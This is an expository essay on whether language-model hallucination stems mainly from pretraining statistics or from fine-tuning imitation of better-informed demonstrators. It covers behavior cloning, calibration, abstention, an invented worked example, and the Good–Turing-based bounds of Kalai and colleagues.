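# Pretraining statistics and fine-tuning imitation as causes of language model hallucination

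## What hallucination is, and what it means to name its main source

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. Nothing in the form or wording of these answers distinguished them from a correct one.

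One leading explanation of such answers is that they come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The other is that they come from fine-tuning, a later and much shorter stage in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Which stage is the main source of hallucination depends a lot on what "main source" means.

### How an assistant is made

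Developers build an assistant such as ChatGPT in stages, and pretraining is the first and by far the largest. They split a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one given probability 0.01. It would be infinite for a token given probability zero, so the model is heavily penalized for ruling out a token that does occur. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in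 a statement gives the probability the model assigns to the whole statement.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text has no labels marking sentences as true or false. The model is trained only on examples of fluent language. This produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, because both follow questions on web pages.

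Supervised fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into one that replies to prompts. People or other models write answers to example prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining. In the settings that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives for OLMo 2, an open model, the only sizable change to the objective is that the loss counts only the assistant's tokens. Supervised fine-tuning is a case of behavior cloning, which means learning to act by maximizing the probability of a demonstrator's actions. Neither what the demonstrator knew nor what the model knows enters the calculation.

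In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises or lowers the probability of similar answers based on a score. The score may come from a program that checks the result, as with a sum, or from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Many developers add preference tuning between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favor the better one. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

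*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of one such project. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger of the two models, training the base model took about 47 days on a large cluster, and post-training took about 9. Near the end of base training, the team added a further 100 billion tokens, which deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning. This matters for any comparison between base models and assistants, because a base model of this kind has already been trained on questions paired with answers before anyone fine-tunes it. The two stages are therefore less distinct than their names suggest.

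### Knowing, abstaining and being calibrated

Nobody can look up a fact in a model's parameters as in a database, so we have to define "knowing" by the answers a model gives. Here, a model knows a fact if it reliably produces it under varied prompts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this by asking PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question ten times, each time with a different set of four worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the greedy answer, produced by taking the most likely token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They classed a fact as "highly known" if the greedy answer was right all ten times, "maybe known" if it was right only sometimes, "weakly known" if only sampled answers were ever right, and "unknown" if no answer was right.

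The capital of the Toledo District in Belize counted as a "maybe" because the model sometimes gave Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan, the national capital. Such cases are common. The four categories held 24%, 23%, 17% and 36% of the facts, so the model knew 24% of them by a strict rule and 64% by a lenient one. The share of facts it didn't know is therefore about twice as large under the strict rule (76%) as under the lenient one (36%).

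*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) divides ignorance further, into facts a model has not stored and facts it has stored but cannot recall. The paper counts a model as knowing a fact if it answers each of four questions about it correctly more often than not. The questions use two phrasings and ask about the fact in both directions (which band first played at this club, and where did this band first play). A separate test checks whether the model has stored the fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact and asking it to complete the passage. Recent frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% without first writing out reasoning. Developers are likely to favor Wikipedia facts in training data, so the stored share may not be as high for other facts, and a stranger's birthday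 may well be missing altogether. Still, a wrong answer to one prompt is weak evidence that pretraining failed to supply the fact.

Abstention is a response such as "I don't know" in place of an answer. A response to a factual question can therefore be right, wrong or an abstention, and accuracy measures only how often it is right. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its model o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. Its later model gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The two models have nearly the same accuracy, but o4-mini was wrong almost three times as often. Graders can differ on what counts as abstention. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) groups replies of the form "I am not sure but maybe" with outright refusals to answer, but a grader who looked only for a name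 or a date would not.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of the days with that forecast, and the same holds for every other percentage. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, take this standard from the statistician Philip Dawid. For language models, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, distinguish calibration about the next token from calibration about meaning. To measure calibration about meaning, they ask the model each question many times, group the replies that mean the same ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and take the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, the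 largest group is right on 70% of the questions where confidence is 70%.

A forecaster can be calibrated but useless, like one who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning in a city where it rains on 30% of days. Similarly, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for a stranger's birthday is calibrated, since each date is right about once in 365 times. If it then writes down one of those dates, it will almost certainly be wrong.

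### Two explanations and three questions

According to the imitation explanation, fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from people who know things it does not, which teaches it to answer whether or not it knows. According to the pretraining explanation, a model that predicts text well must give some probability to false statements about facts it has rarely or never seen. Kalai and Vempala stated this second explanation as a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

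These sound like rival answers to one question. There are really three questions in play, about missing facts, guessing and forgetting.

A model may fail to produce a fact because the training text never mentioned it, or mentioned it only once, perhaps in an obituary. The model may also have stored the fact in a form that the prompt fails to bring out. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) treats this last case as a separate kind of hallucination, and reports that simple classifiers could tell the kinds apart moderately well from a model's internal states. Kim and colleagues separate missing facts from stored ones by rephrasing the question. If any equivalent wording gets the right answer, the model had access to the fact. Trying more wordings can only shrink the set of facts that seem missing, so any count of them is an upper bound, though in their tests the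 labels had mostly settled after about ten paraphrases. The pretraining explanation starts with missing and rare facts, which the imitation explanation takes as given.

A model that lacks a fact can abstain, so a missing fact doesn't produce a falsehood by itself. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this in their 2025 preprint with a system that has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It lacks nearly every fact but never hallucinates. An account of hallucination therefore also has to explain why a model answers when it lacks the fact. The imitation explanation addresses this question. The pretraining explanation does too, at least for base models, because a base model continues a sentence the way such sentences usually continue, and "was born on" is usually followed by a date.

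Fine-tuning can make a language model get facts wrong that it once got right. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on an equal mix of facts the models knew and facts they did not. Accuracy on other facts, which the models had known well beforehand, fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but it held steady when the researchers left out the unknown facts. The models had learned these other facts in pretraining, so a gap in what pretraining taught them does not explain the errors. The researchers also tested whether a learned habit of answering could explain them.

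An experiment can easily confuse the last two. If a model makes more errors after being fine-tuned on unfamiliar answers, it may have learned to guess where it used to abstain, or it may have lost facts it used to know. The error rate alone doesn't distinguish these, so the experiment also has to count abstentions and separate the questions the model could answer before fine-tuning from those it could not.

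### What different studies count

Definitions of hallucination vary enough that two studies reporting hallucination rates may be counting different errors. Older work on text generation used the word for output unfaithful to a source document, and *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) still has a category for unfaithful output alongside one for factual errors. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, use an even broader definition that covers incorrect, contradictory or fabricated content. The formal framework of Kalai and Vempala, as *Innovation* (2026) explains it, defines a fact as anything stated in the body of documents that the training text comes from, regardless of whether it is true. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement Wikipedia does not contain, even a correct one.

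Kaplan and colleagues define hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues use accuracy on test questions as a proxy for hallucination, so a model that began to say "I don't know" would score no better than one that began to make things up.

Researchers use the term "hallucination" inconsistently. Kim and colleagues reviewed papers with the word in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they also surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be distinguished, and 4 said their own work had done so.

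### One ledger, several verdicts

The numbers in this example are invented. A model is asked 1,000 questions and knows the answers to 700. As a base model, it answers those 700 correctly, gives false answers to 270 of the rest, and abstains on the other 30.

The model's developers could fine-tune it on answers the base model does not know. It would then attempt all 300 questions it cannot answer correctly, get every one wrong, and forget 70 facts. With a different post-training method, it would abstain on 270 of those questions and forget nothing.

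| Model | Right | False | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 700 | 270 | 30 |
| After fine-tuning on unfamiliar answers | 630 | 370 | 0 |
| After a different post-training | 700 | 30 | 270 |

Relative to the base model, fine-tuning added 100 of the 370 errors in the middle row, 30 from lost abstentions and 70 from forgotten facts. The base model already made the other 270, or 73%, so pretraining looks like the main source.

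The two assistants share a base model and the same 300 gaps, but one makes 370 errors and the other makes 30. The choice of post-training therefore accounts for 340 of the 370 errors, or 92%. Of these, 270 are guesses on questions where the other assistant abstains, and 70 are errors on facts that the other assistant retains. This comparison uses the same table as before, with a different row as the baseline.

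Gaps in pretraining account for 81% of the errors, not just the remaining 8%. If pretraining had supplied all 300 missing facts and fine-tuning had still erased the same 70, the errors would have dropped by 300, from 370 to 70. The two shares, 92% and 81%, add up to 173%.

The shares sum to more than 100% because 270 of the errors require both a missing fact and training that leads the model to guess. Removing either cause prevents these errors, so each gets full credit for them. Another 30 errors would occur under both kinds of post-training and go away only if the model has the facts. The 70 errors on forgotten facts depend on post-training alone. Making the shares sum to 100% would require a rule for splitting the 270 between the two causes, and the obvious rules disagree. Supplying the facts first leaves 70 errors, or 19%, attributed to post-training, while changing the post-training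 first leaves 30, or 8%, attributed to missing facts. Real causes are probably more entangled, since a model that knew more would also find fewer of its fine-tuning examples unfamiliar and might forget less. Lamba and colleagues, who sort causes by stage into data, training and inference, recognize the same difficulty when they note that errors can propagate from one stage to the next.

Which source is the main one also depends on how hallucination is defined. Under Kaplan and colleagues' narrow definition, the fine-tuned model has 70 hallucinations, all caused by fine-tuning. This definition excludes the 300 wrong answers to questions the model could never answer.

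The choice of questions also affects which source of error is the main one. Kalai and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that models rarely get country capitals wrong, because capitals appear repeatedly in training text. On a test of capitals, the gaps would almost disappear, and forgetting would account for most of any remaining errors. Forgetting would cause very few errors on a test of private people's birthdays, because the model would have learned almost none of them in the first place.

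Which count to use depends on the question. A developer choosing between two post-training recipes for a finished base model needs the count of 340, while someone who wants to know whether the falsehoods were there before any demonstrator wrote an answer needs the count of 270.

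## The argument that imitation teaches a model to make up answers

The imitation explanation is based on a difference in information. A person who writes a demonstration answer can remember a film or look up a date, but the model trained on it receives only the question and the finished text.

Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) made the argument about any system that copies an expert. OpenAI (2022) gave a version of it in the post that launched ChatGPT, as one of three reasons why false answers were hard to fix. The company wrote that supervised training misleads the model because "the ideal answer depends on what the model ...", and the demonstrator knows different things. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked on ChatGPT, applied the argument to factual questions in an April 2023 lecture at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Goldberg's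 *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) explained it at greater length the same month.

The argument has four premises. First, a model knows some facts and not others. Second, the people writing the demonstrations can't see which facts it knows. Third, the loss rewards the demonstrated answer whether or not the model knows it. Fourth, training on questions the model couldn't have answered teaches it to answer new questions without knowing the answers. Only the fourth premise is about how neural networks generalize, and reasoning about the loss can't establish it.

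### Copying someone who can see more

Gao's own example concerns when to ask a question. A demonstrator with more common sense than the model rarely needs to ask for clarification. A model that copies the demonstrator asks just as rarely, although it needs to ask more often. When it doesn't ask, it has to act, and the demonstrator's actions depended on something the model can't see. Call this hidden information *h*. The model can learn only how demonstrators act on average over the possible values of *h*:

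P(action) = Σₕ P(action | *h*) · P(*h*)

Here P(*h*) is the probability of each value of *h* given everything the model can see, and P(action | *h*) is how often demonstrators take the action when they have seen that value.

Minimizing the cross-entropy loss moves a model toward exactly this average. Suppose that demonstrators turn left in 70% of the cases that look identical to the model and right in the other 30%, for reasons only they can see. If the model gives "left" a probability of *q*, its average loss is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 0.7. A model that committed to one direction would have a high loss whenever the demonstrator went the other way. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved more generally that a student that can represent any policy ends up with the teacher's probabilities, averaged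 over the situations the student can't tell apart.

The sum also shows that one can draw an action from P(action) by picking a value of *h* at random, with probability P(*h*), and then doing what a demonstrator who had seen that value would do. This procedure produces each action as often as the imitator does. Imitating someone who saw *h* is therefore equivalent to guessing *h* and then acting as if the guess were an observation. The equivalence concerns only how often each output appears, so the network need not carry out these two steps internally.

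Suppose a demonstrator checks an archive and writes down the year a small theater opened, and the model's knowledge leaves ten years equally likely. The model learns to give each year a probability of 10%. It gives "I don't know" a probability of zero, because no demonstrator who had found the year would write that. P(abstain | *h*) is zero for every *h*, so the sum is zero too. The model therefore states a year and is wrong nine times in ten. If one demonstrator in five fails to find the year and admits it, the model will abstain on 20% of such questions, regardless of how often it lacks the answer itself.

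Gao's title can be misread, because this model is calibrated in the same sense as one that spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays. Gao uses "miscalibration" to mean that the model acts with the demonstrator's confidence instead of the confidence its own knowledge would justify. Schulman drew a similar distinction in 2022 on the podcast Talk RL. He said that next-token predictions are generally well calibrated because the training objective strongly favors calibration, so a model should already have the information it would need to express doubt. He didn't think that getting a model to express doubt about as well as a person does was an insurmountable problem.

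Gao points out that a mismatch also arises when a model knows more than its demonstrators. The model will gather information it doesn't need and then discard it, so its decisions will be as poor as theirs. This is generally less dangerous, though it may make the model look less capable than it is. The hidden variable can also be an ability rather than a fact about the world. A model that sees the same sums as its demonstrators but is worse at mental arithmetic will still use a calculator only as often as they do. Gao's main worry was that developers get no warning of the failure. If a developer tries to put everything relevant into the prompt but forgets one item, the model will answer with that item filled in at random.

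Researchers who train agents in simulated worlds had already found this problem. Weihs and colleagues describe a game, Poisoned Doors, in which copying a better-informed teacher harms the agent. In the version with four doors, one door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code, which the agent has to learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and the good one changes from round to round. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The agent doesn't know, so after imitation it opens one of those three at random and averages −0.67, when it could have got 1 by learning the code. The door with the code corresponds to abstention, a modest but dependable option that the teacher never needed and so never demonstrated.

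*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of hidden variable to study what happens after the model guesses. In its smallest example, one box holds a prize, another holds a frog, and an expert knows which is which. A model of the expert's behavior, without that knowledge, opens either box with probability ½, by the same calculation as Gao's. But in the training data, the box the expert opened always held the prize. If the model treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, when the real chance is still ½. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion, meaning that the model takes its own action as evidence about the world.

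Their correction is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, in the sense used in causal inference. The choice of box then carries no information about where the prize was, and the predicted chance of finding it stays at ½. They tested an imitator with and without this correction on a choice among five slot machines, after it had learned from an expert who favored the best one. In the three 20-round runs they show for each approach, the uncorrected imitator settled on a wrong machine twice, while the corrected one found the best machine every time.

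But the correction would not prevent the guess. A corrected imitator still opens a box at random, but it doesn't then treat its choice as proof that the box holds the prize. For a language model, this difference matters from the second sentence of an answer onward. If a model writes that someone was born on 3 July and then treats that text as though an informed person had written it, it may go on to supply a matching age and star sign. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the prompt reveals most of the hidden information, and large when the prompt is ambiguous and the model can't find out more.

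### A film missing from the model's knowledge

In Schulman's version of the argument, the hidden variable is a fact. According to The Decoder, a technology news site that reported on the lecture, he pictures a pretrained model as a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts from the training text. Fine-tuning teaches the model a function that operates on this graph and outputs answers. Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "sci-fi", which is already in the graph. The model then learns to report information it already has rather than learning anything new about the film.

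Another example in the data asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer is *Solo*. Suppose that the graph contains nothing about this film. The demonstrator's answer is correct, but the model has no route to it from the question. The model can still learn that a question about a film title gets a film title in reply, so it will produce a title when someone asks about an obscure film.

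The loss treats both examples alike, and in fact the unfamiliar one pulls harder. Say the model gives "sci-fi" a probability of 0.9 and "Solo" a probability of 0.01. The initial push on the score of the correct token is proportional to one minus its probability, which makes it about ten times as strong for the film title. (The example is a slightly unlucky one, because the question contains the answer. A model with no record of the film might well guess it, and training would reinforce the lucky guess along with everything else.)

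Goldberg limits the argument to questions that draw on the model's own knowledge. Someone who asks for a summary of a supplied text gives the model everything the demonstrator saw, and someone who asks for a story doesn't need it to be true. When training supplies an answer to a knowledge question that the model lacks, the model may memorize that question and answer. Goldberg considers this harmless but not very useful, since developers want the model to handle questions that aren't in the training data. Or the model may generalize, and learn to make things up. Goldberg concludes that supervised training "teaches the model to lie". "Lie" is a loose word here, because the argument doesn't require the model to have a true answer that it withholds.

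### Whether the habit follows from the examples

The boundary of a model's knowledge is less clear than the picture of a graph suggests. Gekhman and colleagues' strict and lenient rules gave very different counts of known facts, so a large share of questions can't be clearly classed as familiar or unfamiliar to the model. Schulman acknowledged this on Talk RL, saying that models know the facts at the core of their knowledge, and know that they know them, but have a hard time at the edge.

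For the argument to hold, the model must also have some internal sign of whether it knows the answer to a question. Without one, even carefully chosen examples could not teach it to answer only when it knows, so unfamiliar examples could not be what prevents it from learning this. Schulman's point about calibrated next-token predictions gives some reason to think that models have such a sign, because a model that spreads its probability over ten possible years is in a different state from one that puts nearly all of it on a single year.

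A contractor writing answers can't see which facts the model has learned, but the model's developers can put each question to the base model before fine-tuning, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and drop or relabel the ones it gets wrong. Goldberg thought that supervised training could not avoid unfamiliar examples. That seems too strong for short questions with a single right answer. It is more plausible for long answers, which mix true and false claims, because someone would have to check each claim against the model separately.

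Several readers raised a more serious objection in the comments on Goldberg's essay. One thought Schulman meant small-scale fine-tuning, which adjusts only the last few layers of the network and leaves its stored facts alone. This reader argued that training all the weights adds *Solo* to what the model knows, much as pretraining would have done, and that everyone agrees pretraining doesn't teach a model to lie. Another agreed that fine-tuning on the example makes "Solo" more probable the next time, as everyone wants, and asked why even training the last layers would leave the model's knowledge unchanged.

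This is right about the film, since after enough repetitions the model would answer the question correctly and the example would no longer be unfamiliar. But the network stores the new fact by changing weights that it also uses for other questions, and in the early repetitions it is being trained to reply confidently to a question it can't yet answer. At the extremes, it could memorize 10,000 such pairs and behave exactly as before on every other question, or it could learn almost none of them and become more likely to answer any question with something of the right type. The mathematics doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. The sum describes the result of imitation once the model has fitted the demonstrations as well as its information allows, not how a network with billions of parameters, after a few passes over a small dataset, will respond to a question that wasn't in it. Finding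 that out takes experiments with deliberately unfamiliar examples, which a later section describes.

Another reader didn't see how anyone could learn to lie from true answers. The reply is that a student who copies a correct answer key without understanding the subject practices filling in every blank, even though all the answers are true. This assumes that language models are like the student, which is still an open question. One commenter thought the existing evidence pointed the other way, because OpenAI's InstructGPT results showed less hallucination after supervised fine-tuning than before it. That comparison needs separate treatment.

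### A prediction about small models, and a remedy

The demonstrator can also be another model. In early 2023, developers were fine-tuning publicly available models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a method associated with the Alpaca model. Schulman predicted, according to The Decoder, that a smaller model trained this way would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often. Its knowledge graph is smaller than ChatGPT's, so more of ChatGPT's answers fall outside it. Goldberg added that such a model might also learn to abstain when ChatGPT does, and so decline questions it could have answered.

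Small models get more facts wrong anyway, so a high rate of false answers from one trained to imitate ChatGPT would not by itself confirm the prediction. A fair test would train two copies of the same small model, one on ChatGPT's unfiltered answers and the other only on answers whose facts the model had already learned, with the same style and number of examples. If Schulman was right, the copy trained on unfiltered answers should make up more answers to new questions, including questions on which the original model would have expressed some doubt.

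Schulman based his proposed remedy on the observation that models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. He therefore wanted developers to include demonstrations that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. Behavior cloning can teach the model to give such replies but not when to give them, because that depends on what the model knows, and the demonstrator was relying on someone else's knowledge. Schulman wanted to use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to give them. If the model is scored on whether its answers are right, habitual guessing should lower its score wherever its guesses are usually wrong.

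The order of the two steps matters because, as Goldberg notes, reinforcement learning can't reward a model for writing "I don't know" if the model never writes it. An agent in Poisoned Doors faces the same difficulty. Weihs and colleagues argue that if the agent begins by imitating the teacher, it has to unlearn the teacher's policy and then find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long. Training a language model on some demonstrations of abstention first avoids this problem.

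Goldberg also suggests a scoring scheme that gives a high score for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. With scores of 1, 0 and −3, for example, an answer that has probability *p* of being right scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, so answering is better than abstaining only when *p* is above 75%. This scheme needs a scorer that can recognize a wrong answer. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it wrote that its reinforcement learning had no source of truth, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The scorer then in use, as Schulman described it in the lecture, predicted which of two answers people would prefer but not how much better that answer was, which makes it a poor guide to exactly when a model should hedge.

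Goldberg went further than Schulman's two steps require and argued that truthful answers need reinforcement learning. But Goldberg counts any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning. Some developers test a base model on each question, write "I don't know" as the demonstrated answer wherever it fails, and then fine-tune with the ordinary supervised loss, so they are already using a kind of score. The argument therefore supports training on information about the model's own knowledge more strongly than it supports any particular algorithm.

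### Pretraining is imitation too

Gao's argument covers prompting as well as fine-tuning. The post describes prompting GPT-3 to behave like an agent as essentially behavior cloning, because the model then imitates all the demonstration-like text in its training data. As evidence that the problem was real, Gao cited hallucinations by GPT-2 and GPT-3, both of which OpenAI originally released as base models.

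The same derivation applies to pretraining. The writer of an obituary knows when its subject was born, but the model predicting the words after "was born on" often doesn't. Here *h* is the date. Obituaries almost never say that the writer doesn't know the date, so the model learns to give that continuation almost no probability and to spread the rest over dates. Pretraining applies the same loss to far more text, and nearly all of its many writers knew something about their subject that the preceding words didn't reveal. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation learning as the dominant paradigm for understanding how language models learn. The readers who told Goldberg that pretraining doesn't teach models to make up answers relied on an assumption that Gao's version of the argument contradicts.

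This makes the pretraining and fine-tuning explanations much more alike. In both, a model that lacks the facts averages over what they might be. It then produces specific statements, most of them false, because the people who write such statements usually have the facts. Someone who accepts this derivation for fine-tuning has no reason to reject it for pretraining.

It also weakens the claim that fine-tuning *teaches* a model to make things up, because a base model that already completes nearly every sentence about an unknown person with a date has little left to learn about guessing. In the invented example of 1,000 questions, the base model abstained on only 30 of the 300 it couldn't answer, so even the worst demonstrations could make it guess on at most 30 more. Schulman's argument is therefore about how much guessing fine-tuning adds, and fine-tuning can add a lot only if the base model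 hedges or abstains fairly often.

Fine-tuning may also increase guessing by changing whom the model imitates. On Talk RL, Schulman described a base model as an ensemble of all the people who wrote on the internet, which has to infer who wrote the prompt and continue in that style. Fine-tuning narrows the range of styles. Suppose a base model treats a question as equally likely to come from a reference work, which always gives an answer, or from a forum, where 40% of replies amount to "no idea". It will abstain 20% of the time. If fine-tuning on confident answers rules out the forum, the model will stop abstaining without having learned anything about the limits of its knowledge.

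An experiment could distinguish this explanation from Schulman's. If the change of style causes the guessing, training on confident answers to familiar questions should increase it about as much as training on confident answers to unfamiliar ones. If Schulman is right, the unfamiliar questions should cause most of the increase. The two effects could also occur together, and fine-tuning on expert answers in an assured tone would produce both.

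Developers choose the answers used in fine-tuning, so they can match a few thousand demonstrations to what a particular model knows and write "I don't know" where it fits. This isn't possible for the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, which other people wrote for other purposes. No fixed text would suit every model anyway, because the facts a model lacks depend on its size and how far its training has progressed.

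The derivation also does not predict how often an imitator will guess, only that it will. The frequency depends on P(*h*), which is unknown for most questions. Kalai and colleagues instead analyze pretraining in terms of how well a model can tell valid statements from invalid ones. Their argument does not require a demonstrator who knows more than the model, and it gives a lower bound on the rate of false statements.

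## The proof that a calibrated pretrained model must state some falsehoods

How often a pretrained model must state falsehoods depends on how much its training text leaves out, which can be estimated by counting items in the text. The Good–Turing estimate, an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

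Suppose someone collects 20 sentences that each state a person's birthday. Six are about Einstein, four are about Marie Curie, three are about Turing, two are about each of two local politicians, and one is about each of three private people. The estimated chance that a 21st sentence will be about somebody new is 3/20, or 15%. This is because a sentence removed at random from the 20 is statistically equivalent to a new one arriving after the other 19. The removed sentence is about somebody the other 19 don't mention only if it is about one of the three private people, which happens 3 times in 20.

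An estimate from 20 sentences is very rough, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of sentences in the sample. Under a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in the supplement to their 2026 paper, an estimate from a million sentences would be within 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass with 99% probability.

The estimate applies to sentences, not people. The missing mass can be 15% even if the collection includes the birthdays of only a tiny fraction of humanity, because most people's birthdays hardly ever come up in writing.

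### The 2023 bound

Kalai and Vempala applied this estimate to language models. They consider claims whose truth no rule could determine, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard trained on such sentences should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences of this kind will nearly always produce false ones.

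Their simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training set, for any learning algorithm:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each of which contains at most one such claim. The hallucination rate is the probability that the model outputs a false claim when it generates text without a prompt. The singleton rate, which the 2023 paper calls the monofact rate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. The ratio compares the number of true claims with the number of false claims of the same kind. Its factor is 300 because the bound is stated at 99% confidence, and would be 30 at 90%. The last term covers the sampling error in the Good–Turing estimate.

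To measure miscalibration, one groups the claims to which the model gives about the same probability, then finds the average probability of each group's claims in real text. Miscalibration is the total probability one would have to move to make the model match these averages. It is zero if the claims that the model generates with probability *z* have an average probability of *z* in real text.

Some of the probability in real text belongs to facts that the training set doesn't contain. A calibrated model therefore has to give claims missing from the training set about as much total probability as real text does. Nearly all of these claims are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

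Kalai and Vempala need a regularity assumption to show that the model cannot tell which unseen claims are true. Given the training data, every unseen claim must be equally likely to be a fact and must have the same expected probability in text. They also prove a looser version in which some unseen claims may be up to *r* times as likely as the average, but this multiplies the ratio term by *r*.

A much higher general bound is impossible. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorizes the facts in its training data and outputs a random unseen claim with probability equal to the singleton rate. With high probability, the program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate. It would be useless as a language model, but a calibrated model can in principle have a hallucination rate this low.

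The singleton rate depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about lunches are the only record of the lunch they describe. A calibrated model would then be wrong in about half of its statements about lunches. Collecting more text would not necessarily lower this rate, because in many collections where frequencies follow a power law, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

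The 2023 bound is too weak to use for birthdays. Each true date has 364 false ones, so the ratio term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is below zero unless more than 82% of the training facts are singletons. The bound works for lunches because there are vastly more possible false reports than true ones.

### From generating statements to judging them

In a September 2025 preprint, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues derived the singleton rate in a different way. Their version allows for prompts and abstentions, and it gives a useful number for birthdays. They compare generating valid text with the apparently easier task of judging whether text is valid, and prove that a model that would be a poor judge must also generate errors.

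The proof divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E, which contain |V| and |E| texts. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a text *x* in the source of the pretraining data, and *q*(*x*) the probability the model gives it. The proof assumes that the source never produces an error. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

To test a judge, toss a fair coin. On heads, draw a text from the pretraining source, which will be valid. On tails, pick one of the errors in E, all with equal chances. The judge has to say which kind of text it is looking at. Any language model can serve as a judge if we count *x* as accepted when *q*(*x*) is greater than 1/|E|. This threshold is the probability with which the tails draw picks any particular error, so the judge accepts a text when the model would produce it more often than a blind choice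 among errors would produce a given error. Let *m* be the share of cases that the judge gets wrong. Theorem 1 is then

err ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

Let T be the set of texts above the threshold. Then δ is the absolute difference between the total probability the model gives to T and the total probability of T in the pretraining source: δ = |*q*(T) − *p*(T)|.

The proof counts the judge's mistakes on each side of the threshold.

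Above the threshold, the judge's mistakes are the errors it accepts. Each appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so it adds 1/|E| to 2*m*. The model generates each of these errors with probability greater than 1/|E|, because they are above the threshold. Accepted errors therefore add at least as much to err as they do to 2*m*.

In the set B of all texts at or below the threshold, the mistakes are the valid texts that the judge rejects. A valid text *x* turns up in the test with probability *p*(*x*)/2, so these mistakes add *p*(B) to 2*m*. Every text is in either T or B, so *p*(B) and *q*(B) also differ by δ, and *p*(B) is at most *q*(B) + δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of *q*(B), because B contains at most |V| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of *q*(B) is the probability that the model gives to errors in B, which is also the amount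 those errors add to err. The rejected valid texts therefore add at most that amount, plus |V|/|E| + δ, to 2*m*.

Adding the two sides gives 2*m* ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is Theorem 1 with the terms in a different order.

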